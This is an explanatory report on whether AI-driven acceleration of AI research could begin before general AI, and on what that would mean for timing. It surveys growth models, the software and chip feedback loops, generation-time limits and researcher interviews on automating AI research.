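# Could an intelligence explosion come before general AI, and what would that mean for the timing of transformative change?

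## What would it mean for an intelligence explosion to come before general AI?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, and each improved system speeds up the next improvement, so that years of progress happen in months or less. General AI, or AGI, is AI that performs about as well as skilled people across nearly all intellectual work. In popular accounts, general AI usually comes first, and it then starts improving itself faster than any human laboratory could, because it can do AI research along with everything else people can do.

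General AI does not logically have to come before an intelligence explosion. AI research is one profession among many, and an AI system might excel at it while remaining a poor lawyer or hospital manager. If so, the explosion could begin before any AI system was general, and forecasting when general AI will arrive would be the wrong way to predict when the explosion starts.

### Good's argument

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, then spending a little more to build one with that of a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine. At that stage, he expected an "explosive" development in science, far faster than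 any before it. He guessed this would happen in 1978.

The version that people usually quote came three years later, in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good argues that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky (2013) reprints this passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good only implies the repetition, in which the first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at AI research as well as at everything else.

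Good's definition includes generality. A machine that surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities is already general AI and much more, so in his version the explosion cannot come first. But his argument uses only one of those activities, the design of machines. The inference would still work if the definition left out medicine, law and poetry, because a machine that beats every person at designing machines can still design a better designer. Granting the rest of the argument, a machine that surpasses people at everything is sufficient for an explosion, but nothing in Good's paragraph makes it necessary.

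The shorter premise could still be no easier to satisfy. Designing AI systems well might take such broad knowledge and judgement that any machine able to do it would be general anyway. Whether it does is an empirical question about what AI research involves.

The claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is the weaker part of the paragraph, whether or not the AI is general. As the philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, pointed out, it assumes that a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even full automation of AI research may not cause an explosion, if each new idea is harder to find than the last or if some scarce input holds up the whole process.

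Good's explosion also starts only once a machine is better than every person, and the loop may not need that much either. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, written when GPT-4 was a current model, called the idea of a human research phase followed by a separate machine research phase "probably too all-or-nothing". Researchers were already handing small tasks to language models. If that help makes the next generation of models easier to build, and researchers can hand more to that generation, progress speeds up well before any single system can do all of the research.

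### How AI gets better

The case for an early explosion depends on what improving AI involves. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, describes much of modern science as choosing a direction, running experiments and sanity-checking the results, and AI research fits this description. For example, a researcher suspects that a different mixture of training text would help a model learn faster. An engineer writes the code, the team trains one small model on the old mixture and one on the new, and somebody checks that the difference is real. If the gain holds up at larger sizes, the team uses the new mixture in the final training run, the long computation that produces the model a company releases.

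All of this uses computing power, or compute. Laboratories use experiment compute to try out ideas, training compute for the final training run, and inference compute to run finished models for customers or their own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. They found no public figure for the share of research spending that goes on inference, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

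Successful research raises algorithmic efficiency, which means that developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, on the same hardware. That is equivalent to a steady gain of about 2.5 times a year.

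Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 100 units of compute. Over the next year it doubles its number of chips, and its researchers make training three times as efficient. The next run uses 200 physical units and achieves what would have taken 600 with the old methods, so effective compute has grown sixfold. Without the new chips, it would still have tripled. A threefold gain in efficiency is realistic, since the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect include about 3 times a year for pretraining, the first stage of training, and 10 times a year for all stages together.

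That simple multiplication may overstate the gain possible without new chips. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that efficiency had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for models at the largest scale but only 1.5 for small ones. Some better methods give their full benefit only on bigger computers, so a laboratory with no new chips might get less than the threefold gain in the example.

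Even so, automated research could improve efficiency soonest, because those improvements come from software. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarizes a September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, compares the thousands of people now working on frontier AI research with the equivalent of millions more that copies of a capable AI system could add. AI could also speed up chip design or the construction of chip factories, but those feedback loops take longer because they depend on physical processes.

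### Two meanings of general AI, and several of explosion

Whether an intelligence explosion can come before general AI depends partly on what "general" means. In the broad sense given at the start, a general system matches skilled people in nearly all intellectual work, including work that has nothing to do with computers. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* uses a narrower sense. It describes the AI systems at the start of the explosion as being "as smart as expert AI researchers/engineers" and argues that they could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year. In that sense, AGI comes first almost by definition, because the automated AI researchers that drive the explosion are what the essay calls AGI. Two people can therefore agree on every event that will happen and still disagree about whether AGI came first. From here on, this report uses "general AI"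 in the broad sense, which leaves the question open.

The word "explosion" is also ambiguous. GovAI's summary uses it to mean years of AI progress compressed into months or less, which specifies how fast progress happens but not what causes it. By that definition, a single tenfold jump in the speed of research would qualify even if the speed then stayed constant, because it would fit ten years of progress into one.

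Economists tend to care more about whether the process sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues define *self-sustaining acceleration* as the condition in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. With those inputs held fixed, progress is accelerating if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes less time than the last. If every doubling takes the same time, growth is exponential but does not count as acceleration. The condition does not require progress to be fast. Doublings of 12 months, then 11 and a half, then 11 would satisfy it, and few people would call that an explosion. The condition may also hold for a while and then lapse, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

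They reserve "intelligence explosion" for a much stricter case, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Doubling times show how a model can produce this. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the sum 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … never exceeds twelve months, so capability passes every finite level within the year. If the doublings instead take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and so on, each time being twelve months divided by the number of the doubling, they also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. Capability then grows faster than any exponential curve but never becomes infinite in finite time.

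Ord shows that this in-between kind of growth is mathematically possible. The standard models exclude it because they assume that the rate of improvement is proportional to a fixed power of the current level, and in equations of that form any growth faster than exponential ends in a vertical asymptote. He doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity. People who use these models expect them to stop fitting before that point, much as exponential growth in an animal population stops when food runs short.

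Whether AI progress could become infinite hardly matters to whether an intelligence explosion could come before general AI. A useful working definition of an intelligence explosion is AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that sustains itself and fits years of progress into months or less.

Some authors instead define an intelligence explosion by its result. Muehlhauser (2012) requires that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, which would rule out by definition an explosion that stops short of general AI. Ord, by contrast, complains that many recent economic models have no term for how intelligent each AI system is. They track how efficiently the systems run, so only the amount of AI labour grows. He calls the result an efficiency explosion and thinks of it as a rough lower bound, since the same systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

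Transformative change is also a separate event. It means change in the economy, science and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whichever AI system causes it. Yudkowsky distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up, using Robin Hanson's model of an economy staffed by computer emulations of human brains as his example. That economy doubles within months, although it contains no mind smarter than a human one. Conversely, AI research could accelerate rapidly inside a few companies for some time while most other industries carried on much as before.

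### Four readings of "before"

An intelligence explosion coming before general AI most naturally means that the explosion starts first and then produces general AI. AI systems that are strong at AI research but uneven at other tasks accelerate AI progress, and the systems they help build become general, either during the explosion or as its result.

An explosion could also start and end without producing general AI. Systems might improve very quickly at work where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and parts of mathematics, and then run out of improvements that these skills can find. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration in such narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term than one in the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. If the explosion ended this way, general AI would have to come later, through a further discovery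 or the slower accumulation of chips and data. Someone who says "the explosion comes first" could mean either this or an explosion that produces general AI, and the two lead to very different expectations for the coming decades.

General AI might instead come first, as Good assumed. This would happen if some part of AI research, perhaps judging which experiments are worth running, were among the last intellectual skills that machines acquire. An intelligence explosion might not follow soon, or at all. General AI could be too expensive to run in large numbers, or new ideas could have become so hard to find that even a vast artificial workforce only kept progress steady.

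Finally, an intelligence explosion and general AI might arrive together, because the same missing ability could be delaying both. For example, if AI systems cannot yet learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings, the breakthrough that fixes this might complete the automation of research and make the systems general within the same few months. Neither event would have a precise date, so observers might never agree on which came first, and for most purposes the order would not matter.

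Whether an intelligence explosion comes before general AI affects how soon general AI arrives. If general AI is thirty years of research away at today's pace, and an explosion that doesn't depend on it multiplies that pace by ten after three years, general AI arrives before the end of the sixth year. If the explosion has to wait for general AI, general AI still takes thirty years.

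## What kinds of intelligence explosion are there?

An intelligence explosion driven by better software requires AI to master one profession, while one driven by new chip factories also requires it to master mining, construction and much of heavy industry. So whether general AI has to come first depends a lot on what the AI systems are improving. The speed of an explosion is a separate matter, and depends mostly on how long each round of improvement takes.

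### Software, chip technology and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI systems find better training algorithms, better data and better ways of using finished models, and the resulting systems find still better ones. In the chip technology loop, AI systems take over the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds TSMC's chipmaking machines). Better chips give more computing power to every AI system, including those designing the next chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. The extra chips run more AI, which designs better robots and builds more factories.

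Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the loops in that order. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can generate the training data they need from their own work. Chip research is also mostly intellectual work, but much of the knowledge is held by specialists at other companies, who pass it on through apprenticeship. Their tasks are more varied, and their experiments happen in the physical world, so a computer can't score the results automatically. Chip production probably comes last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

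The delays in the loops lengthen in the same order. Developers need about three months to train a new frontier model, although they can improve a finished model much faster. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but a few new chips make little difference. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, which suggests factories would need about a year to print as many new chips as the world already had. Building a new factory takes years. So even if AI learned to do chip research on the same day as software research, the software loop would start first.

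### How far each loop could go

All three loops eventually reach a limit. Forethought, the research organisation where the three authors work, estimates how much progress is possible before then in a companion note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). The estimates are in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute.

The software estimate starts from human learning. A person's brain performs roughly 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 operations to train, which would make it 100,000 times less efficient than a person. That leaves at least five orders of magnitude. The brain is unlikely to be the limit either, since people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study and evolution designed the brain by blind search. Forethought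 allows another four to ten orders of magnitude for this, so the total comes to between 9 and 15, with a midpoint of 12. (The summary of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives 13, while its detailed estimate gives 12.)

This is a very rough figure. It treats one operation in an artificial network as equal to one in a brain, which might be wrong by a large factor in either direction. It also starts from an AI that already matches top experts. Software may in principle have room for 12 orders of magnitude of improvement, but systems with much more uneven skills might not be able to find all of it.

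The estimate for chip technology has a firmer basis in physics. Landauer's limit, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. If each operation erases about ten bits, an ideal chip could perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips performed about 10^13 when Forethought made the calculation, which leaves room for a little over six orders of magnitude of improvement. Only about two of these look reachable with the current type of chip.

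Energy sets the limit on chip production. AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, and that share could perhaps grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the economy's total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, or about five orders of magnitude more. Capturing all of the sun's output from space would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

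Davidson and colleagues translate these numbers into capabilities using the rule of thumb that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced about one jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By that rule, software alone could produce up to four such jumps. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, gaining all 12 orders of magnitude would take about 25 years. A large software explosion would achieve much of that gain in months.

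### How general the AI has to be

Each new feedback loop will probably join those already running, because AI that can do chip research will most likely be doing software research already. Davidson and colleagues therefore consider three kinds of explosion plausible. In a *software explosion*, better software is enough to drive rapid progress. An *AI-technology explosion* also needs better chips, and a *full-stack explosion* needs more chip factories too.

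| Explosion | Work that AI has to take over | Longest delay in the loop | Total room in effective compute | Rough odds that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research and engineering | Training new models (months) | About 12 orders of magnitude | 50% |
| AI-technology | AI research, plus all research on computer hardware | Printing new chips (many months) | About 18 | 75% |
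| Full-stack | AI and hardware research, plus all the labour of building and running chip factories | Building factories (years) | About 23 on Earth, 32 with all the sun's energy | 90% |

The odds are guesses by Davidson and colleagues, who assume that AI has already taken over all the relevant work and leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

Of the three kinds of intelligence explosion, a software explosion could most easily come before general AI, because it requires the least of AI. The systems have to do everything that an AI company's technical staff do, but they need other skills only if AI research turns out to draw on them. A software explosion is also the least likely of the three to keep accelerating. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that it would at about one in two, even if AI replaced every AI researcher.

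An AI-technology explosion needs a much broader system. Hardware research draws on optics, chemistry, materials science and precision engineering, and much of the know-how isn't written down. AI that could learn all of this would be much of the way to general AI, although it might still be a poor teacher or negotiator. This explosion could conceivably come before general AI, but probably not long before.

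A full-stack explosion needs manual work, such as mining ore and building factories, as well as the intellectual work that general AI covers. People could do part of the manual work for a while. *The Industrial Explosion* points out that AI that directs human workers needs only cognitive advances and will probably arrive before fully autonomous robot factories. But AI would still have to plan, engineer and manage a long supply chain, and by the time it could do that, it would probably be general or very close to it.

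Davidson and colleagues sketch three scenarios that combine these explosions, and each suggests a different place for general AI:

- In the gradual scenario, software and chip research never sustain acceleration by themselves. A full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later. General AI would then probably come before the fastest part.
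- In the bumpy scenario, a rapid software explosion slows down after about three orders of magnitude, which is one GPT-sized jump. If general AI was further away than that when the explosion started, it would have to wait for better chips or more factories.
- In the rapid scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months. The new technology also shortens the delays in the chip loops, so they take over before software progress noticeably slows. An explosion that began with uneven systems would have the best chance of ending in general AI here.

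### Growth curves

Most models of these loops use the same equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is a measure of AI capability, and in recent models it is usually algorithmic efficiency. The left-hand side is the speed at which A is rising, and k is a constant. The exponent p determines how much a higher level of A speeds up further improvement, and it depends partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Different values of p give very different curves:

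- When p is 0, A rises by the same amount every year.
- When p is between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get bigger, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = ½, for example, A grows roughly with the square of time.
- When p is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential.
- When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity at a definite date. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote.

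The date of the asymptote is very sensitive to p. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the asymptote comes after two years. If p is 1.2, each doubling takes 87% as long, and the asymptote comes after nearly eight years. If p is 1.01, the asymptote comes after about 145 years.

Ord replaces A^p with A log A to get his in-between growth, which is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. In his example of how this might arise, A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive when there are more colleagues to learn from. If each researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of the total, the whole workforce contributes A log A. The doubling times then shrink roughly like the earlier series of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months.

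In a continuous equation, growth could easily drop out of the narrow range between exponential growth and an asymptote if ideas got harder to find or researchers duplicated one another's work. Ord agrees that this makes the range look like a mathematical curiosity. But a continuous equation assumes that every improvement instantly helps with the next one, which isn't true of AI development.

### Generation time

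AI improves in steps. Researchers find a better method, train a model with it, and only then have a better model to help with their research. Ord calls the time one cycle takes the *generation time*, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

For example, suppose that p = 2 and k = 1 in the equation, and that A starts at 2. In the continuous version, A reaches infinity after half a unit of time. Suppose instead that each trip round the loop takes one full unit and adds A² to A. The first trip is then only half finished when the continuous version reaches infinity. A is 6 after the first trip, 42 after the second, 1,806 after the third and more than three million after the fourth. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A stays finite over any finite period, because each trip adds a finite amount and takes a full unit of time.

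A fixed generation time therefore rules out an asymptote, however fast the improvements grow. So does a generation time that shrinks but never falls below some minimum. Reaching infinity by a definite date takes infinitely many trips before that date, so the generation times must add up to a finite total. Generation times that halve on every trip do, but generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly.

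Ord shows that if the generation times shrink fast enough, the size of each improvement hardly matters. Adding 1 to A on every trip is enough to reach infinity. Even smaller and smaller additions work, provided that their sum has no upper limit. This reverses the usual picture, in which the explosion comes from each AI system being so much better than the last. An asymptote requires the trips to keep getting shorter, however productive each one is.

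This also makes data on AI progress harder to interpret. Some measure of AI could grow by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after without approaching an asymptote. If the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and stay finite forever. But anyone applying the standard equation to those three months would conclude that an asymptote was coming. Ord concludes that once the model includes generation time, growth is by default faster than exponential but has no asymptote.

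### Solomonoff's example

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the mathematician Ray Solomonoff studied an early version of this loop. He assumed that the work of a few thousand scientists and engineers halved the cost of computing every four years, and that the cost would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. Starting from a time when machines equal to the whole human community cost $100 million, with $10 million a year spent on them, his equations went to infinity after about 11 years. This took less than five years with ten times the spending, and about 21 and a half years with a tenth of it.

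Solomonoff didn't require general AI in the broad sense. His first machines would have human-level problem-solving ability "in several fields", and he wanted to begin with mathematics and science, particularly computer science. Like later modellers, he didn't take the infinity literally, but he considered a growth factor of at least 100 very likely during those 11 years.

Ord gives a simpler version of the idea. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

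Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because making a new generation of chips in factories takes that long. The doublings then take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3.

| Time since the start | Computing speed without a minimum | Computing speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
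| 3 years 6 months | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | – | 512 times |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 times |

The two histories are identical for the first three years and nine months, so measuring speed during that time could not tell them apart. Over the next three months, the first history goes through infinitely many doublings, while the second goes through only one. After that, the second history grows exponentially at a steady eight times its original rate. Each year then brings as much progress as eight years would have at the original rate, which still counts as an explosion under the working definition.

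The second history settles into exponential growth because each generation improves speed by the same factor. If each generation only added a fixed amount, growth would eventually become linear. If the factor kept rising, growth would keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity.

### Training time as a minimum

Three months is also realistic for software, since developers took about that long to train a frontier model in early 2025. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how much this training time would slow a software explosion.

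In the note's central case, once AI has taken over AI research, software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, which corresponds to a p of about 1.2. But new training methods only help after somebody has trained a model with them, so doubling the overall pace also means halving the training time. Developers can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, in half the time, instead of a more capable one. The pace then doubles after six doublings, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining has a much larger effect in an extreme case where the pace would otherwise have doubled with every doubling of efficiency, because it raises the number of doublings needed from one to two.

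This calculation assumes that training runs get shorter gradually as research speeds up. Retraining has a larger effect if AI takes over research suddenly, while training still takes 100 days. In one of Forethought's simple models of this case, capability goes to infinity after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it. If training initially takes 30 days instead, capability goes to infinity after 10 months. Forethought considers an explosion of less than 10 months unlikely if training initially takes 100 days.

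These models still reach an asymptote despite retraining because they assume training can get faster without limit. Ord rejects this assumption, and the arithmetic supports him. Cutting a 90-day training run to one day uses up a ninetyfold gain in efficiency, or about two of the 12 orders of magnitude that software may have left. Cutting it to one minute uses up about five. Since the room for software gains is finite, training time can't fall all the way to zero, even if developers spend every gain on shortening it. The 16 months are better read as a rough time until very advanced AI, or until the model stops applying, than as the date when progress becomes infinite.

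Developers can also improve AI without training a new model from scratch. They can fine-tune an existing one, give it better tools or rewrite its scaffold, the software that organizes how the model works on a task. Some of these changes take a day or less, so Davidson and colleagues think effective compute could conceivably double every day at some point. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that selected improvements of this sort were worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in compute. A 30-fold increase is just under five doublings, so at one doubling a day, gains of that size would run out in less than a week. To sustain that pace, developers would have to keep finding new improvements.

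Ord expects the improvements from very short loops to run out quickly. Loops range from seconds, for redesigning a scaffold, to decades, for inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. The very short ones cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. A model that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold might gain something from the first few attempts, but the underlying model stays the same. Further progress would soon require training a new model, so each generation would again take as long as a training run.

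A minimum generation time doesn't determine the speed of an explosion, because that also depends on how much each generation improves. If a generation takes three months and doubles algorithmic efficiency, efficiency grows 16-fold in a year. At the recent rate of about threefold a year, that is two and a half years of progress, which hardly counts as an explosion. If each three-month generation instead improves efficiency tenfold, efficiency grows 10,000-fold in a year, equivalent to more than eight years of progress at the recent rate.

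### The phases of an explosion

Putting a minimum generation time together with a ceiling on capability gives a curve with several distinct parts. Ord numbers them from 0 to 3 and considers this a plausible course for an explosion, if one happens:

- **Phase 0:** People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI does more and more of the research, and the generation time falls from human towards machine speed. The growth rate itself is rising, so this is the only phase in which growth is faster than exponential.
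- **Phase 2:** AI does all the research, and the generation time has reached its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in phase 0.
- **Phase 3:** Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows until the curve is flat.

The standard equation with p above 1 might describe phase 1 quite well but fail as soon as the generation time stops falling. Even then, Ord points out, a large but steady speed-up could be dangerous. But he doesn't think the whole sequence is likely. According to the summary of an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, he believes AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

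The ceiling in phase 3 could be much lower than the physical limits suggest. Besides the limits of chips and algorithms, Ord mentions weaknesses in the AI that started the process and a lack of training data for some skills. Both matter most for an explosion that begins with systems good at AI research but uneven at other tasks, because progress might level off before they have all the skills needed to be general.

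## Can AI take over AI research without being general?

A software explosion can come before general AI only if AI systems can do the whole job of an AI company's researchers and engineers while still being poor at many other jobs. A good machine learning researcher usually can't practise law or run a hospital, so AI research evidently doesn't require the knowledge of those professions. But the same person could probably have become a lawyer with different training. To do AI research, an AI system might need that same general ability to learn and judge, or it might need only skills learned for this one job.

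### The tasks that make up AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which takes its name from the US government's database of occupations, divides the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. A coarser division is enough to show where generality might matter:

| Task | What it takes | When a mistake shows |
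|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Knowing the field, and sensing which ideas will pay off | After months, sometimes only after a full-size training run |
| Designing experiments | Statistics, and knowing what evidence would settle the question | After days or weeks, if at all |
| Writing code | Programming | Within seconds or hours, when a test fails |
| Running and debugging experiments | Knowledge of the hardware and software, and persistence | Within minutes or days |
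| Judging results | Scepticism, and a sense of how much evidence is enough | Often only when somebody tries to build on the result |
| Building training data | Programming for some data, and knowledge of medicine, law or other fields for the rest | After training, and sometimes only to an expert |

Coding and debugging are the parts of AI research that are easiest to separate from general ability. In 2024, eight researchers described their work for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and engineering tasks such as these took up more of their time than anything else. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. They said that to automate more of their work, AI would have to become more reliable and more original, and get better at open-ended planning, deep reasoning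 and reasoning over long contexts.

Historians and engineers need those abilities too, and an AI system that had them in full would probably be useful in many professions. The more of them AI research requires, the less likely it is to be automated long before other intellectual work.

### Reasons to expect early automation

Situational Awareness argues, "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." AI research happens entirely on computers, so automating it doesn't require robots. The essay adds that some of the biggest advances of the past decade were very simple, such as adding the input of a layer in a neural network to its output, or rescaling the numbers that pass between layers. These examples show that the changes were easy to code, but not that they were easy to find, because researchers could have tried thousands of equally simple changes that would have achieved nothing.

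A computer can also score much of the work automatically, for example by measuring how fast a training program runs or how well the resulting model predicts text. Developers can then use reinforcement learning, in which an AI system attempts such tasks many times and is rewarded for better scores. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite evaluations in which AI agents beat human experts at two tasks with a fixed score to improve: optimizing small language models and using weaker models to train stronger ones.

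AI companies can train AI to do AI research using data from their own work, mainly examples of how people do that research, as Davidson points out in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. They also have a strong motive to automate this work, because the researchers they would replace are scarce and expensive. Davidson thinks fewer than a hundred top researchers may be driving the biggest innovations, and Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to attract some of them.

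Finally, an AI company can use a new research system as soon as it is ready, without getting it professionally licensed or winning customers' trust. A new drug, by contrast, needs months or years of laboratory work before anyone knows whether it is effective.

### What 25 researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, in August and September 2025. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

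Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and eventually runs the whole cycle. One company researcher thought that a model that was "really good at coding" would be "almost already very good" at machine learning research. But fifteen participants distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part is validation, because AI can easily produce many ideas but somebody has to tell the good ones from the bad. A PhD student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

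The researchers also named milestones that would change their minds, most often in coding. A professor would be impressed by 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, because a system that could write them could rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks. The PhD student wanted an AI system to propose a new way of improving models after their initial training and confirm that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. A researcher at a large technology company wanted models to get better at evaluating ideas in fields whose papers they hadn't trained on.

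Current models are "spiky", meaning they are excellent in some domains, such as mathematics, and much weaker in others, such as creative writing. A startup founder suggested that an intelligence explosion would become more likely as models became less spiky, because a spiky model gets stuck wherever it lacks competence. This is a good argument about weaknesses that affect AI research, but it doesn't apply to all weaknesses, since a model that is weak at creative writing could still design a good training run.

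The participants were more divided than sceptical about intelligence explosions. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome.

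Both groups had reasons to lean the way they did. Company researchers see new systems first, but their employers depend on investors. Several academics said that talk of an explosion could damage a career. Field and colleagues looked for people who had published on self-improvement or attended related workshops, and found ten of the 25 through personal recommendations and contacts, so the sample wasn't random. They also used a weak definition of automated research, which only required an AI system to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. Someone could expect that to happen soon and still doubt that AI would ever do the whole job.

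### Objections and replies

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Tülu 3 language models, doubts that AI can soon do all of AI research. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, published in 2025, he describes machine learning research as messy work in which researchers poke around in the data, develop intuitions and sometimes start an expensive training run on a hunch. AI systems are better suited to improving a narrow score by rapid trial and error. Lambert's Tülu 3 team found that a small dataset meant to teach the model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find, and nobody would have made it by working towards a mathematics score.

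Defenders of early automation reply that intuition is a form of prediction, which AI can learn. Situational Awareness reports an account from an intern at a frontier company, who kept suggesting experiments whose results a senior researcher said he could already predict. The senior researcher had learned to do this from years of experiments, and developers could train an AI system to predict the outcomes of millions. This seems most promising for small experiments, because companies run so many of them. Decisions like training GPT-3, or scaling up reinforcement learning to produce OpenAI's reasoning model o1, are rare, so AI would have few examples to learn from. AI might therefore acquire good judgement about small improvements long before it can choose a new direction for the field.

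Slow feedback makes training harder too. If a decision takes three months to prove wrong, a system can't practise it thousands of times. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, built a set of research engineering tasks called RE-Bench, but its *AI R&D Evaluation Report* acknowledges that these are smaller than real projects, with clearer objectives and shorter feedback loops. Researchers partly avoid the problem of slow feedback by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained the original on eight GPUs in a few days. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that plentiful AI labour could also watch every experiment constantly and stop unpromising ones early, although some expected only a small benefit. But small experiments can't fully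 test methods that give their full benefit only at large scale.

Researchers also need to learn on the job, which AI systems do badly. Kirgis and colleagues mention an Epoch AI experiment in which three leading models played a complex board game and kept notes on what they had learned. None had improved after 30 attempts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), agrees that poor on-the-job learning and the need for large amounts of data may seriously limit current AI. But he isn't sure that automating AI research requires solving either problem. Thousands of deployed agents could pool their experience. Developers could update the model regularly, keep its notes in very large files and build new training exercises for any skill it lacked. He thinks greatly scaled-up versions of current systems could plausibly automate all or almost all AI research in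 this way, and that the accelerated research would soon produce the missing breakthroughs.

If Kokotajlo is right, the intelligence explosion comes first and supplies the abilities that AI still needs to become general. But retraining takes time. Suppose AI can acquire a deep new skill only when a new model is trained. It might do every task in AI research without human help, but the research could still be slow, because a project that needed five new skills in succession would have to wait for five new models.

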